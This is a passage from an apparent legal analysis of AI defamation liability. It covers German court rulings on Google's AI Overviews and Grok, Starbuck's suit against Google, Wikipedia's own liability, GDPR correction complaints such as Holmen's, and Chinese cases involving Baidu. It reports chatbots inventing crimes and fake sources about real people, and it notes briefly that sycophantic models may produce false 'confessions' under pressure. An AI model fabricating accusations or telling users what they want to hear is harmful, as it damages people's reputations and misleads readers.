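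German law distinguishes a direct interferer, who causes a violation, from an indirect one, who contributes to someone else's. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice treated search engines as indirect interferers, which have to act only once they are notified of an obvious violation. An operator becomes a direct interferer if a reasonable user would think it had visibly taken responsibility for the content. The Federal Court had advised caution before concluding that an operator had taken such responsibility, but LG München I reached that conclusion.

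The court relied partly on the form of the Overviews, which answered the question with a "yes", used headings found in none of the sources, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do. It gave most weight to statements in the Overviews that appeared in none of the linked pages. No linked page connected the publishers with the other firms or accused them of frequently changing names. The court attributed the result to Google because Google had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms.

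The 2018 ruling had spared search engines because the internet would be unusable without them and because they can't investigate millions of strangers' pages. LG München I found that neither reason applied. People can navigate the internet with ordinary links, and Google could have checked the Overviews against their own sources. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection, because the publishers could not sue the owners of the cited pages, who had never made the accusations. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a false statement that took some work to disprove.

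Google argued that users know to distrust AI and can follow the links. The court responded by comparing the Overview to a newspaper's front page. German publishers are liable for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The court added that the Overviews contained no hint that they might be unreliable, so it did not decide, like Durkin, what effect a prominent warning would have.

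LG München I also held that the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, did not protect Google, because Google was not acting merely as a host. Article 6 of the DSA protects a hosting service from liability for information that its users supply, as long as the service does not know the information is illegal and acts quickly once it does. The court noted that the article still allows courts to order a service to end a violation, so even a protected host can face an injunction. The protection is therefore more useful against claims for damages than against injunctions.

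The publishers had complained twice, so the court did not decide whether Google had to check an Overview before anyone complained. It rejected the idea that Google needed to act only on obvious violations.

Taking the accusations one by one, the court classed "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is harsh or unreasonable. But this opinion rested on the false link to other firms. An algorithm had also produced it, and it did not express anyone's conviction, so Google's freedom of expression carried less weight.

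Other accusations were statements of fact damaging enough that Google had the burden of proving them, and reviews by unknown customers were not sufficient proof. LG München I added that Google had adopted such complaints as its own by writing new sentences based on them. This reasoning goes further than the rest of the ruling because it covers accusations that may have had some basis in a source.

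The injunction, which is not limited to Germany, forbids eight statements about the first publisher and seven about the second, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The update did not help Google, which had given no binding promise and could not rule out that the texts would return. The publishers lost on two points. The court considered the claim that they worked with a debt collector too mild to shift the burden of proof, and they had not disproved it. Another statement they objected to did not appear in either Overview, and the court would not forbid a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves.

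*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google said in June it would appeal and called the errors specific and narrow. Cases about interim injunctions cannot reach Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so this one can go no higher than the appeal court in Munich unless the parties also fight a full lawsuit. A case from Hamm may reach the Federal Court of Justice first. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, reports that the appeal court there based a similar duty on unfair-competition law in May 2026 and allowed a further appeal.

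### Berlin, Hamburg and Aachen

On 1 June, four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court described AI Overviews very differently (LG Berlin II, 2026). A perfume distributor had sued Google for trademark infringement and unfair competition because AI Overviews and AI Mode listed cheaper imitations, with links to the sellers, when users asked for "scent twins" of its brands. The court rejected both claims. It held that a reasonably attentive user recognises the feature as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to write its own content. It also found that Google had no decisive influence on the content, which depended on what other people had published.

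The two results are compatible. A trademark claim in the EU depends on whether a company uses a brand in its own commercial communication, and Google does not sell perfume. A magazine that wrote an article about imitation perfumes would be its author, but would not normally be using the brands to sell its own goods. The distributor could therefore have lost even if the court had agreed that the text was Google's. Its complaint was also about the mention of its brands, not about false accusations. *KI Flash* (2026), from the German law firm SKW Schwarz, argues that the rulings are compatible because the Berlin texts largely kept to what the search results contained, while the Munich ones added their own conclusions.

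This reconciles the two courts' results better than their reasoning. The Munich judges thought that Google alone controls the algorithms, while the Berlin judges thought that Google does not steer the content. They also disagreed about what an ordinary user would understand from the links. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* finds the Berlin view of control shaky, because the provider chooses the model, its settings and the structure of the answer. That seems right, although a provider can control a system without knowing what it will write about a particular company. As for the links, Pew found that people rarely click them, which suggests that few check the sources but does not show whom they regard as the author.

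The Hamburg order of 23 September 2025 (LG Hamburg, 2025) concerns a post in which Grok gave a user on X a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The list included the campaign group Campact, with the claim that a large share of its funding came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any federal funding, directly or indirectly. The court held xAI responsible because it had adopted the post by presenting it on Grok's own account. The court also thought users would give Grok's statements particular weight as fact, since Grok itself described them as fact-based.

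The Hamburg court reaches the same result as the Munich court in a few sentences and without a hearing. xAI had the chance to respond on the facts but offered nothing, so the court did not have to address a developer's best arguments. Grok's post was also public and appeared under a named account, so it looks more like somebody's own statement than a search summary does.

A court in Aachen has since agreed with the Munich court. A doctor found that AI Mode had attributed another former professor's suspension, criminal conviction and employment disputes to him. On 24 September 2026 the court forbade three versions of the text, according to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026). It relied expressly on the Munich court's reasoning, and also on Google's refusal to act after two complaints. In 2025 a Frankfurt court had accepted that a false Overview could be unlawful, but it dismissed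 the suit because the one at issue was not false, PPC Land reports.

The German rulings mostly agree on false statements about a person or company. But they come from lower courts, which do not bind one another, and a developer whose system has summarised its sources accurately can still invoke the Berlin reasoning.

### Why "according to Wikipedia" is not a defence

Beginning an answer with "according to Wikipedia" is more honest than hiding the source, but it does not normally protect whoever repeats a false accusation. Under the republication rule, which American states generally follow, a person who repeats a defamatory statement is as liable as the one who first made it. Without this rule, anyone could avoid liability for spreading a rumour by crediting it to somebody else. "The treasurer says Marlowe stole the money" may accurately report what he said, but a court would still ask whether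 she stole it.

German law covers people who pass on a claim as well as those who assert it, and the Munich injunction forbids Google to do either. Speakers can avoid liability by clearly distancing themselves from the claim, but naming the source will not always be enough.

Section 230 makes an exception for some online copying because it protects "users" as well as services. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's highest court held that a woman who had posted someone else's article in internet newsgroups was immune. A newspaper that printed the same article would not have been immune.

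Several privileges may also protect a person who repeats an accusation:

- **Fair report.** American law protects a fair and accurate summary of official proceedings, such as a court judgment. Wikipedia is not an official record, so "according to the court" is in a better position than "according to Wikipedia", provided that it is true. States differ on whether the privilege covers a lawsuit on which no judge has yet acted, which would matter for the treasurer's suit against Marlowe.
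- **Neutral reportage.** In *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), a federal appeals court protected the *New York Times* when it accurately reported a prominent organisation's serious charges against public figures. Few courts have followed it, and Pennsylvania's highest court rejected the privilege in 2004.
- **The wire service defence.** In some states a newspaper may reprint a story from a reputable news agency if it has no reason to doubt it. German law has a similar privilege. A developer would struggle to extend either to Wikipedia, whose own policy tells editors not to treat its articles as reliable sources.
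- **Reporting on suspicion.** German media may report an unproven accusation if there is enough evidence for it, the public has a real interest, and the report includes the accused person's side without prejudging the outcome. A chatbot that drops Marlowe's denial would fail this test, and it cannot easily ask her for a comment.

### Three versions of the Marlowe answer

The result for a developer depends heavily on what the source contains. The table gives the likely outcomes if the damaging claim is false, though no American court has ruled on the Section 230 question in any of these situations.

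| Source and answer | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The source contains the claim and the answer repeats it faithfully | Section 230 might apply; if not, Marlowe must still prove fault | Injunction likely after a clear complaint, uncertain before one |
| The answer strengthens the claim | Section 230 probably does not apply; Marlowe must prove fault | Injunction likely |
| The source does not contain the claim | Section 230 very probably does not apply; Marlowe must prove fault | Injunction likely, as in Munich and Aachen |

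**Faithful repetition.** Suppose Wikipedia falsely states that Marlowe served two years in prison, and a chatbot repeats the claim, crediting Wikipedia. If the chatbot quotes the sentence word for word, the developer has its best claim to immunity in the United States, because an editor provided the information and the chatbot only displayed it. Immunity is much less certain if the chatbot paraphrases. Under the *Roommates.com* test, the developer could argue that the editor supplied everything that made the sentence defamatory. On Cox's reading, the chatbot created a new sentence, so the developer has no immunity. Without immunity, the republication rule applies, though Marlowe might find it hard to show that the developer was careless to rely on a page nobody had questioned.

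German courts could also decide either way. The comment in LG München I about customer reviews suggests that rewording a source's claim is enough to adopt it. But two of the court's main reasons don't apply when the answer is faithful to its source, because comparing the Overview with the source would not reveal the error, and Marlowe would have somebody else to pursue. The Berlin description of a new search format fits this case best. Under that approach, Google would probably have to act only after a complaint showed a clear violation.

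**A stronger claim.** The source reports that the treasurer accused Marlowe of falsifying accounts, and the chatbot answers that she falsified them. This is close to deleting "not" from a user's post, so an American court that follows *Roommates.com* would probably refuse immunity. The fair report privilege also fails because the summary is no longer accurate. Sergii Grybniak's suits against Google and X may test how large a change has to be. In Germany, the Munich court expected Google to do the kind of check that would reveal this difference, which is comparing the answer with its source.

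Omissions are harder to judge, because an answer that mentions the treasurer's lawsuit but not its withdrawal contains no false sentence, yet readers may conclude that the case is still open. LG München I held that an implied claim counts only if it is factual and readers can hardly avoid inferring it. American courts also recognise defamation by implication, but they differ on how clearly the speaker must have intended or endorsed the implied meaning, and that test is hard to apply to a statement no person composed.

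If neither the cited pages nor any other page states that Marlowe went to prison, no other content provider supplied the information, so Section 230 seems unlikely to protect the developer. The main uncertainty is that the claim might have come from a forgotten web page in the training data, and the developer may be unable to prove that it did.

A developer could instead blame the user who asked. A Munich copyright ruling on language model outputs, which is on appeal, addresses this point. According to its headnotes (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), the operator controls what the model produces in response to simple prompts, but may lose that control to a user who provokes the output. If courts apply this distinction to defamation, it would support an objection like the one Google raised against Starbuck, but would not help a developer in a case involving an ordinary search for Marlowe's name.

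### The encyclopedia's own exposure

If the falsehood really is in Wikipedia, Marlowe would almost certainly lose a suit against the Wikimedia Foundation in the United States. The foundation only hosts what volunteers write, and Section 230 was meant to protect such hosts. A New Jersey judge dismissed a literary agent's claim against the foundation on this ground in 2008. Marlowe could sue the editor who wrote the sentence, but she might know only an account name or an IP address.

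An AI developer could therefore be exposed to liability for a false sentence that its system only repeated from Wikipedia, while the Wikimedia Foundation would be immune for the same sentence. xAI has a weaker legal position on Grokipedia than the foundation has on Wikipedia, because xAI's own model writes the articles.

In Europe the foundation has to respond to complaints, because the DSA protects it as a host only until it learns that specific content is illegal. German courts took a similar approach before the DSA. In 2013 the appeal court in Stuttgart held that the foundation does not have to check articles in advance but must act once it learns of a violation. In 2018 a Berlin court ordered it to remove allegations about the computer scientist Alex Waibel, although the article had cited a German television report for them.

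In the most prominent recent suit, the Indian news agency Asian News International (ANI) sued the foundation in the Delhi High Court in July 2024 for 20 million rupees. ANI's Wikipedia article reported that critics had accused the agency of serving as a propaganda tool for the government and of distributing material from fake news websites. The article attributed these accusations and cited published sources, but ANI argued that they were false and defamatory. The foundation replied that it provides the technology and does not write the articles. Indian law protects intermediaries on roughly that basis, and India's Supreme Court held in 2015 that they need to remove content only after a court order or a government notification.

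In August 2024 a judge ordered the foundation to disclose details of three of the editors. When it had not done so by September, he threatened to ask the government to block Wikipedia in India. The two sides later agreed that the foundation would deliver the court papers to the editors itself, without revealing their names publicly. In October the court also ordered the foundation to remove a separate Wikipedia article about the lawsuit, and the foundation took it down worldwide.

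In April 2025 the High Court ordered the foundation to remove the disputed statements about ANI, partly because the statements relied on editorials and opinion pieces. The Supreme Court set that order aside the same month because it considered an instruction to delete all false, misleading and defamatory content too broad to carry out, but it allowed ANI to apply again over specific passages. In May it also overturned the order against the article about the lawsuit, holding that the public and the press must be free to debate cases before the courts. Neither ruling decided whether the statements about ANI were defamatory or whether the foundation was liable for them.

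## What the developer knew and what it did after a complaint

Even if an American court treated the answer about Edda Marlowe's prison sentence as the developer's statement, she would still have to prove that the developer was at fault. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* points out that defamation law presumes an identifiable human speaker. Fault usually means something that this speaker knew or neglected to do. A chatbot has no state of mind that the law recognises, and nobody at the company has read the answer, so claimants have to look for fault among the people who designed the system, tested it or handled complaints about it.

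### Negligence and actual malice inside a company

To show negligence, a private person such as Marlowe could argue that a careful developer would have tested how its system handles people who share a name, or would have acted on her complaint sooner. Her claim would not depend on anyone at the company having heard of her before she complained, and she would need to show only that carelessness was more likely than not.

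However, the damages she could recover may be limited. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a private person who proves only negligence can be compensated for actual injury but not for presumed harm. Actual injury includes humiliation and distress as well as lost money. The Court later confined that rule to matters of public concern.

Actual malice, which public figures have to prove, depends on what particular people knew or suspected. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors that articles in its own files contradicted. The Court held that the files did not prove knowledge, because the employees responsible for the advertisement had to know of the errors themselves. By the same reasoning, a correct Wikipedia article in Google's search index does not prove that anyone at Google knew an AI Overview was wrong.

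Recklessness also requires more than gross carelessness. Under *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the people responsible must actually have had serious doubts about whether the statement was true. The claimant must also prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for negligence. Knowing that chatbots sometimes invent things does not count as serious doubt about a particular statement, but a complaint can give an employee reason to doubt a specific answer. This is why public figures who sue developers rely heavily on complaints.

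### Robby Starbuck's dispute with Meta

Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has sued two developers. Fortune reported that in August 2024, while he was campaigning against the motorcycle maker Harley-Davidson, an unhappy dealership posted a screenshot of an answer about him from Meta's AI. He sued Meta in Delaware in April 2025, alleging that its chatbot had falsely said he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

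Lambert notes that the two sides settled four months later. Meta also took Starbuck on as an adviser on political bias in its chatbot, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in techyes' *Google robby starbuck defamation lawsuit ai chatbot*. Because they settled, no court decided whether Meta was at fault or whether the dealership's screenshot counted as publication.

### What Starbuck told Google

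Starbuck began complaining about Google earlier. The account below comes from Delaware judge Meghan Adams's opinion of 24 July 2026. She took the facts from his legal complaint and did not decide whether they were true.

In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a well-known white supremacist. Bard also produced arguments for executing him when asked. On 13 December he posted about this on X and tagged Google, its chief executive Sundar Pichai and one of its chief scientists. A Google employee contacted him the same day, and they then corresponded by email.

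In February 2024 Google merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini. Starbuck posted again on 22 February and also tagged a senior director in Google's AI divisions, who then followed his account. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help him without success and had submitted her resignation the day before.

The complaint is vague about the next seventeen months. Starbuck then sent Google written complaints on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and Google's legal department received them. All 22 statements he is suing over date from after the 12 August complaint, and they fall into roughly five groups.

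| Subject of the alleged statements | Number | Dates in 2025 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual misconduct | 9 | 14 August–9 October | At least eight women had accused him |
| The Capitol riot | 4 | 15–27 August | He was involved in it |
| Other abuse, stalking or harassment | 4 | 14–19 August | An ex-wife, who does not exist, had accused him |
| Convictions or a criminal record | 4 | 19 August–17 October | He shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment |
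| Military service | 1 | 14 August | He falsely claimed to have served |

Starbuck says Google's AI tools made all of this up, including the sources they cited, and Google does not contend that any of the statements are true. A Google spokesperson told reporters that most of his allegations concerned Bard hallucinations that the company had dealt with in 2023, according to the ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) also describes the case as being about Bard. The complaint includes Bard's answers as background, but Google had retired the Bard name eighteen months before the first of the 22 statements.

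The dates could also help Google by making publication harder to prove. Seventeen of the statements date from 14 to 27 August, five of them from the first day. That looks more like someone collecting evidence than like the public coming across false answers.

Four of the statements also repeat the accusation from the Meta case that Starbuck took part in the Capitol riot. Eugene Volokh, in Reason's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, thought the two suits involved different models and largely different fabrications. But by August 2025, news reports about the Meta suit had repeatedly mentioned Starbuck alongside the riot. Those reports may have made other companies' systems more likely to produce the same false association, though nothing in the record shows that this happened.

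### A low bar for the complaint

Google asked Adams to dismiss the suit, arguing that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements, had not alleged facts that would show actual malice, and had not described the kind of damage required by the law of Tennessee, where he lives. Adams rejected all three arguments, but under a standard that is very easy for a claimant to meet.

A Delaware complaint survives if it is reasonably conceivable that the claimant could win on the facts alleged. Adams described this as a test of possibility. She accepted vague allegations as long as they told Google what the claim was, and drew every reasonable inference in Starbuck's favour. Google suggested that defamation claims must meet a higher standard, but she found no Delaware case that clearly imposed one. Volokh and Bambauer call the state's pleading rules "unusually permissive" in *Can AI Libel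 You?*

Federal courts require a complaint to be plausible, which is more than possible but less than probable. James Keene's suit is in federal court, so his claims had to pass a harder test than Starbuck's. Surviving dismissal is therefore weaker evidence for the strength of Starbuck's case than for Keene's.

On publication, Starbuck alleged that his children and colleagues had received the statements. He also described two people who had approached him in 2025. One was a woman whose mothers' group was considering supporting his business causes until a member found a Google AI biography that mentioned assault allegations. The other was a stranger who had read something on Google AI and believed that Starbuck had been part of the Capitol riot.

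Google objected that Starbuck had not named these people. Adams replied that no case required Starbuck to name them at this stage, though Starbuck's lawyer conceded that they would probably have to give evidence eventually. Google also relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*, where the reader had not believed the answer. Adams pointed out that the Georgia court had ruled only after the parties had exchanged evidence, and that Delaware law does not require a claimant to prove that the reader believed the statement.

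Google argued that its disclaimers prevented any reasonable reader from relying on the answers and counted against actual malice. The disclaimers were not in the complaint, and Adams refused to take notice of them independently. She wanted to know what they said, how prominent they were, and whether the people who asked about Starbuck had seen them. She added that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer would affect a claim of deliberate falsehood, which is part of what Starbuck alleges.

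Both sides accepted for the purposes of the motion that Starbuck is a public figure, which means he has to show actual malice. Google objected that nobody had shown the court the two written complaints of 2025, so nobody could tell which false statements they mentioned. Adams agreed that she did not know, but reasoned that the complaints might have identified the same 22 accusations and reached the people responsible for Google's AI, who might then have done nothing. Google had not produced the complaints either, and she would not assume that they were useless to Starbuck.

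Google also said that its legal department was the wrong recipient because engineers control what the system produces. Adams was not convinced that lawyers bore no responsibility for the output, since many people manage such a system together. Starbuck will still have to show that whoever was responsible knew or seriously suspected that the statements were false.

Adams also gave some weight to the older posts on X. Those posts were about Bard and involved different accusations, but Bard had been combined with Gemini, so the two might share what she called a "defamatory design". Google had argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no rule that required this explanation in a complaint, though a jury may well want to hear it.

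One of her reasons is harder to apply to AI than to newspapers. She noted that inventing sources can be evidence of actual malice. A reporter who makes up a source knows that it does not exist. When a language model makes one up, this shows that the system is unreliable, but not that any employee knew about that particular falsehood.

Tennessee, unlike Delaware, does not presume harm from a defamatory statement, and Google argued that Starbuck had not described a real injury. Adams answered that emotional distress is enough under Tennessee law and that Starbuck had described it. Starbuck says he fears an attack on himself or his family, that the FBI is investigating death threats against him, and that the assassination of the commentator Charlie Kirk has made his fear worse. The complaint therefore survived under either state's law, so Adams did not have to choose between them.

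The case can now move to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. No later ruling appears to have been published. Starbuck is seeking $15 million.

### The chatbot's "admissions"

Starbuck bases some of his allegations on answers from Google's own AI tools. He says one answer stated that false claims about him had reached 2,843,917 unique users. Another attributed the claims to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people Google's executives disagree with politically. A third, which the ABA Journal quotes, described "a specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about him.

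Google argued that Starbuck was being inconsistent. Most of his complaint describes a system that constantly produces falsehoods about him, yet he wanted the court to believe these answers. Adams responded that dismissing them would mean inferring that the AI's answers were never true, and at this stage she could not draw inferences in Google's favour. She thought it at least possible that the system tracked its users and had counted correctly, and also that it could examine its own design and had reported a real bias. She called the second theory "sensational" but would not reject it before seeing evidence.

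The user count was important to her reasoning. If millions of people had received something false about Starbuck, she could infer that some of them had received the 22 statements. Without that number, the accounts of the two people who approached him would still support a finding that what they had read was published, but she would have had much weaker grounds to infer that anyone else had seen a particular statement, such as the one about the shooting.

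Volokh calls the admissions "red herrings". He does not think an AI system's statements about the facts or the law are admissions by its developer, or even evidence of the facts. Unlike an employee authorised to speak for Google, a chatbot answering a member of the public has no authority to make admissions on the company's behalf, and its answers come from the same process as the fabrications.

The user count is especially weak. A model is trained before it goes into service, so its training cannot include a count of later conversations. It could report a real count only if Google had connected it to usage records, and there is no obvious reason to give a public chatbot that access. When asked how many people saw something, a model can predict a plausible seven-digit number, just as it can predict a plausible birthday.

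The claim about engineered bias is harder to dismiss completely, because experiments have found that models can sometimes describe tendencies they acquired in training. But Starbuck's allegation is about what Google's executives intended. A model could have information about that only if it appeared in the text the model was given or trained on. Developers also train chatbots to be agreeable, so a user who repeatedly accuses one of lying over a long conversation may eventually get a confession. Google says that manipulative prompts produced this one, and the full conversation would help show whether that is true.

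Discovery should produce much better evidence on both points. If Google kept records of past answers, they could show how many users received the accusations. Emails and training instructions could show whether anyone wanted the system to treat conservatives worse. If they contain no sign of that, the chatbot's answer will be weak evidence of intent.

### What a complaint proves when the answers change

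The developer may be unable to find the chatbot sentence Marlowe complains about, just as Mark Walters and Fred Riehl could not reproduce the embezzlement accusation a day later. A newspaper that receives a complaint can look up what it printed.

Suppose the false statement about Marlowe's prison sentence appears at random in one of every 200 answers to a particular question. An employee who checks her complaint by asking the question ten times has about a 95% chance of never seeing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the employee would need to ask about 600 times. If 10,000 people ask the question, around 50 will read that she went to prison. A few answers without the false statement therefore do not show that her complaint was mistaken or that a correction has worked.

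It would be unfair, though, to treat every failure to reproduce an error as recklessness. An employee who tries honestly, finds nothing and has only Marlowe's word for what she saw may have no serious doubt about the system's answers. That is much harder to claim if she provides a screenshot with the date, the product and the exact question, or evidence that the statement is false, such as a court's confirmation that it has no record of a case against her. Starbuck's written complaints may have contained all of this, but he does not say so in his lawsuit.

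New accusations are a bigger difficulty than changes in wording. If Marlowe reports the statement that she "served two years for fraud" and the chatbot later answers that she "was jailed for two years after a fraud conviction", the accusation is the same, and the developer already knows it is false. Starbuck told Google in 2023 that Bard had falsely linked him to a white supremacist, and two years later he alleged that Google's AI tools had accused him of rape, stalking and a shooting. His first post did not inform Google that these other accusations were false.

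Starbuck's better argument is that Google learned its system was unreliable on the whole subject of his criminal record. An employee who has seen a system invent several crimes for the same man has reason to doubt the next one, even before checking it. Under *St. Amant*, that could amount to serious doubt about answers on his criminal record, though not about answers on where he was born. If courts accept this argument, a well-documented series of complaints would help a plaintiff more than a single complaint, and a developer might have to do more than block the exact sentences reported to it.

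A complaint about Bard is weak evidence of how a newly trained replacement will behave. The new model may have been trained on many of the same web pages, in which case an error caused by a shared name could well return, but an error that was more or less a random guess may never recur. Google merged the two products under one name, but that does not show whether Adams's suggestion of a shared design is correct.

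However, the company's employees and records remain when a model is replaced. If Google confirmed in 2023 that an accusation was false, it would still know that after switching to a new model. The developer could test each new model against past complaints before release. A repeated falsehood, as Keene alleges happened with the Butner statement, is therefore better evidence of fault than a new falsehood about the same person. It is still not conclusive for a public figure, because the employees responsible may have sincerely believed their correction was working.

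The rule that knowledge has to reach the responsible people also creates a bad incentive, because a company might be safer legally if it sent complaints to a department that had no contact with the engineers. Adams refused to separate the lawyers from the engineers at this stage, which makes that strategy riskier, though she left open what Starbuck will have to prove later. If a private person sues, the arrangement could itself be evidence of negligence, since a careful company would make sure complaints reached someone who could act on them.

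### Complaints under European data protection law

Europeans have another route, which does not depend on what the developer knew or intended. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in the EU and in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Article 5 requires organisations that process personal data to keep it accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Article 17 gives them a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, for example if the processing is unlawful.

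Under these rules Marlowe could ask the developer to correct the statement about prison. The developer would normally have to respond within a month, or within three if the request was complex. If it refused, she could complain to her national data protection authority without paying a lawyer. She would not need to show that anyone had read the answer or that it had damaged her reputation, and it would not matter whether she was a public figure. The authority can order a correction and impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

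The best-known complaint of this kind concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT about himself and got the answer that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on his behalf. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model, and to fine the company.

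By then ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people, and it no longer gave the same answer about Holmen. noyb argued that this was not enough, because the false association might still be in the model. noyb also directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company instead of its Irish subsidiary, which is relevant to whether Norway or Ireland should lead the case. No decision on the complaint appears to have been published.

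noyb had already complained in Austria in 2024 about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date and could only block it, which would mean blocking everything else about the person too. That answer raises the main legal difficulty, which is what exactly a developer has to correct. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority took the view that a language model does not store personal data at all, so people can exercise their rights over its answers but not over the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, said later that year that some models do contain personal data and that each has to be assessed separately. On the Hamburg view, stopping the false answer about Holmen would be enough. On the Board's view, he might also have a claim to changes in the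 model.

A task force of the same Board took a firmer position on warnings in its 2024 report on ChatGPT. It welcomed notices that answers may be wrong, but said they were not enough to comply with the accuracy principle, because users are likely to take the answers as fact. If regulators follow this view, a disclaimer would be a much weaker defence in Europe than it was for OpenAI in Georgia.

The route works best for plain falsehoods. If an answer accurately reported the treasurer's lawsuit, Marlowe would have little to correct unless the chatbot had left out something important, such as the suit's withdrawal. A label like "extremist" is harder to challenge because the GDPR offers no test for whether a judgment about someone is accurate. Authorities also have to weigh a request for erasure against freedom of expression. In a 2022 case about search results, the EU's Court of Justice held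 that people who want Google to remove a link to inaccurate information must provide evidence that it is manifestly inaccurate. Google does not have to investigate for them.

Companies cannot use these rights, because the GDPR protects only information about living people. Northfold could not ask to have a false statement that it finances violence corrected, and the two Munich publishers and Wolf River Electric could not have relied on the GDPR for statements about their businesses. Marlowe might be able to ask for a correction if the statement also identified her, for instance by adding that the charity's director had approved the payments. Otherwise an organisation has to rely on defamation law or unfair competition rules.

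### Damages

The regulation also allows people to claim compensation in court, but no court appears to have ordered a developer to pay damages for a chatbot's defamation under any of these laws. According to techyes, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2025 that no American court had done so, and the main American rulings since then have only allowed cases to continue. The German courts issued injunctions, which are backed by fines payable to the state. Meta's agreement with Starbuck was a private settlement.

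On 25 September 2024, Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, found that the search company Baidu was suggesting words such as "sentenced" alongside his name. Baidu's AI answers then falsely stated that he had received a three-year prison sentence, and showed a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. Legal Daily's *【法治舆情】舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026) reports that he sent Baidu a legal letter and complained repeatedly through Baidu's hotline and a government hotline, but the false statements never completely disappeared.

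Baidu argued that AI hallucinations are unforeseeable accidents of a young technology, and that holding it liable would be too harsh on innovation. The courts still found Baidu at fault. That finding is easy to understand, since it is hard to call an error unforeseeable after the person concerned has reported it several times, as Li had. The courts also noted that the answer clearly identified him. But they refused his claim for money, including 150,000 yuan for lost earnings, because the technology was at an early stage and Baidu had taken some steps to put things right.

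MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) describes the appeal ruling as a signal that Chinese courts will hold developers accountable without making them strictly liable. NetEase's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026) reports that Baidu eventually gave Li a written apology and that its AI now seems to block his name.

Another Chinese court did award money over a false statement written by AI, but against the user who published it. After a livestreamer's death, a man asked an AI tool to write a video script about the streamer's illness and to add details from online reports. The script accused the streamer's team of pressing for more broadcasts after a doctor had ordered rest. According to the Beijing Internet Court's account in Caijing's *案例丨AI生成不是免责事由！发布者未尽核实义务侵害他人名誉权应担责* (2026), he used the script without checking it and could not prove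 the accusations. The court ordered him to apologise to the streamer's agency and pay part of its losses.

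## What developers can do, and what each measure costs

A court can forbid a developer to repeat a false statement about Edda Marlowe, but engineers still have to find a way to keep the model from producing it. They can act before the model writes anything, check the answer while the model is writing it, or respond after Marlowe complains. Most measures that remove false statements also remove some true ones, and others make answers slower or longer.

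### Before the model writes

A system can most easily separate the two Edda Marlowes before it searches, by asking the user which one they mean. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, a model asked for the Giants' roster, for example, should ask which of three teams the user means, unless earlier conversation makes it clear. If asked about colleges in Rochester, it should assume the user means Rochester, New York, answer, and mention that they might have meant another Rochester. OpenAI reasons that unnecessary questions waste people's time, so the model should ask only when a wrong guess would cause serious problems or the request is too ambiguous.

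A question about someone's prison record should meet that test. Detecting that a second Marlowe exists is difficult, because a search for "Edda Marlowe prison" may return only pages about the bookkeeper, and those pages are consistent with one another. Software could use ages, jobs and cities to sort the retrieved pages by person, but only if the pages give those details. The user may not be able to help either, since an employer who has only the name on an application doesn't know which Marlowe has applied.

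For accusations of crime or sexual misconduct, a developer could also require a primary record, such as a court judgment. This would stop many invented convictions, since no judgment would exist. It would not stop the error about Marlowe, because the bookkeeper's conviction is genuine and appears in court records under the same name. Court records can also be missing. Authorities expunged James Keene's conviction, many courts do not put judgments online, and most sexual misconduct never leads to a trial. The *New York Times* reported allegations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein in October 2017, months before prosecutors charged him, and a chatbot that required court records would have had to leave them out. Records are more useful for deciding how to word an accusation than whether to include it. Without a judgment, the chatbot could say that a newspaper had reported an allegation,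 but not that the person had committed the offence.

Requiring two sources protects against one publisher's mistake only if the sources are independent. Software can look for copied text and shared ownership, and should do so before the model receives the pages, because Schuster and colleagues found that telling models to ignore repetition was usually not enough. Reworded copies are harder to find, and some people create them deliberately. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to use its products to mislead search engines or AI systems with networks of sites "posing as unaffiliated sources corroborating the same claims", but the policy cannot stop someone who uses another company's model.

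The two-source rule works poorly for people and organisations that few outlets cover. Only one newspaper reported the treasurer's lawsuit against Marlowe, so the rule would exclude the lawsuit even if the reporting was careful. If the developer applied the rule to favourable statements too, the chatbot might leave out most of Northfold Relief's work, because only the charity's own website describes it.

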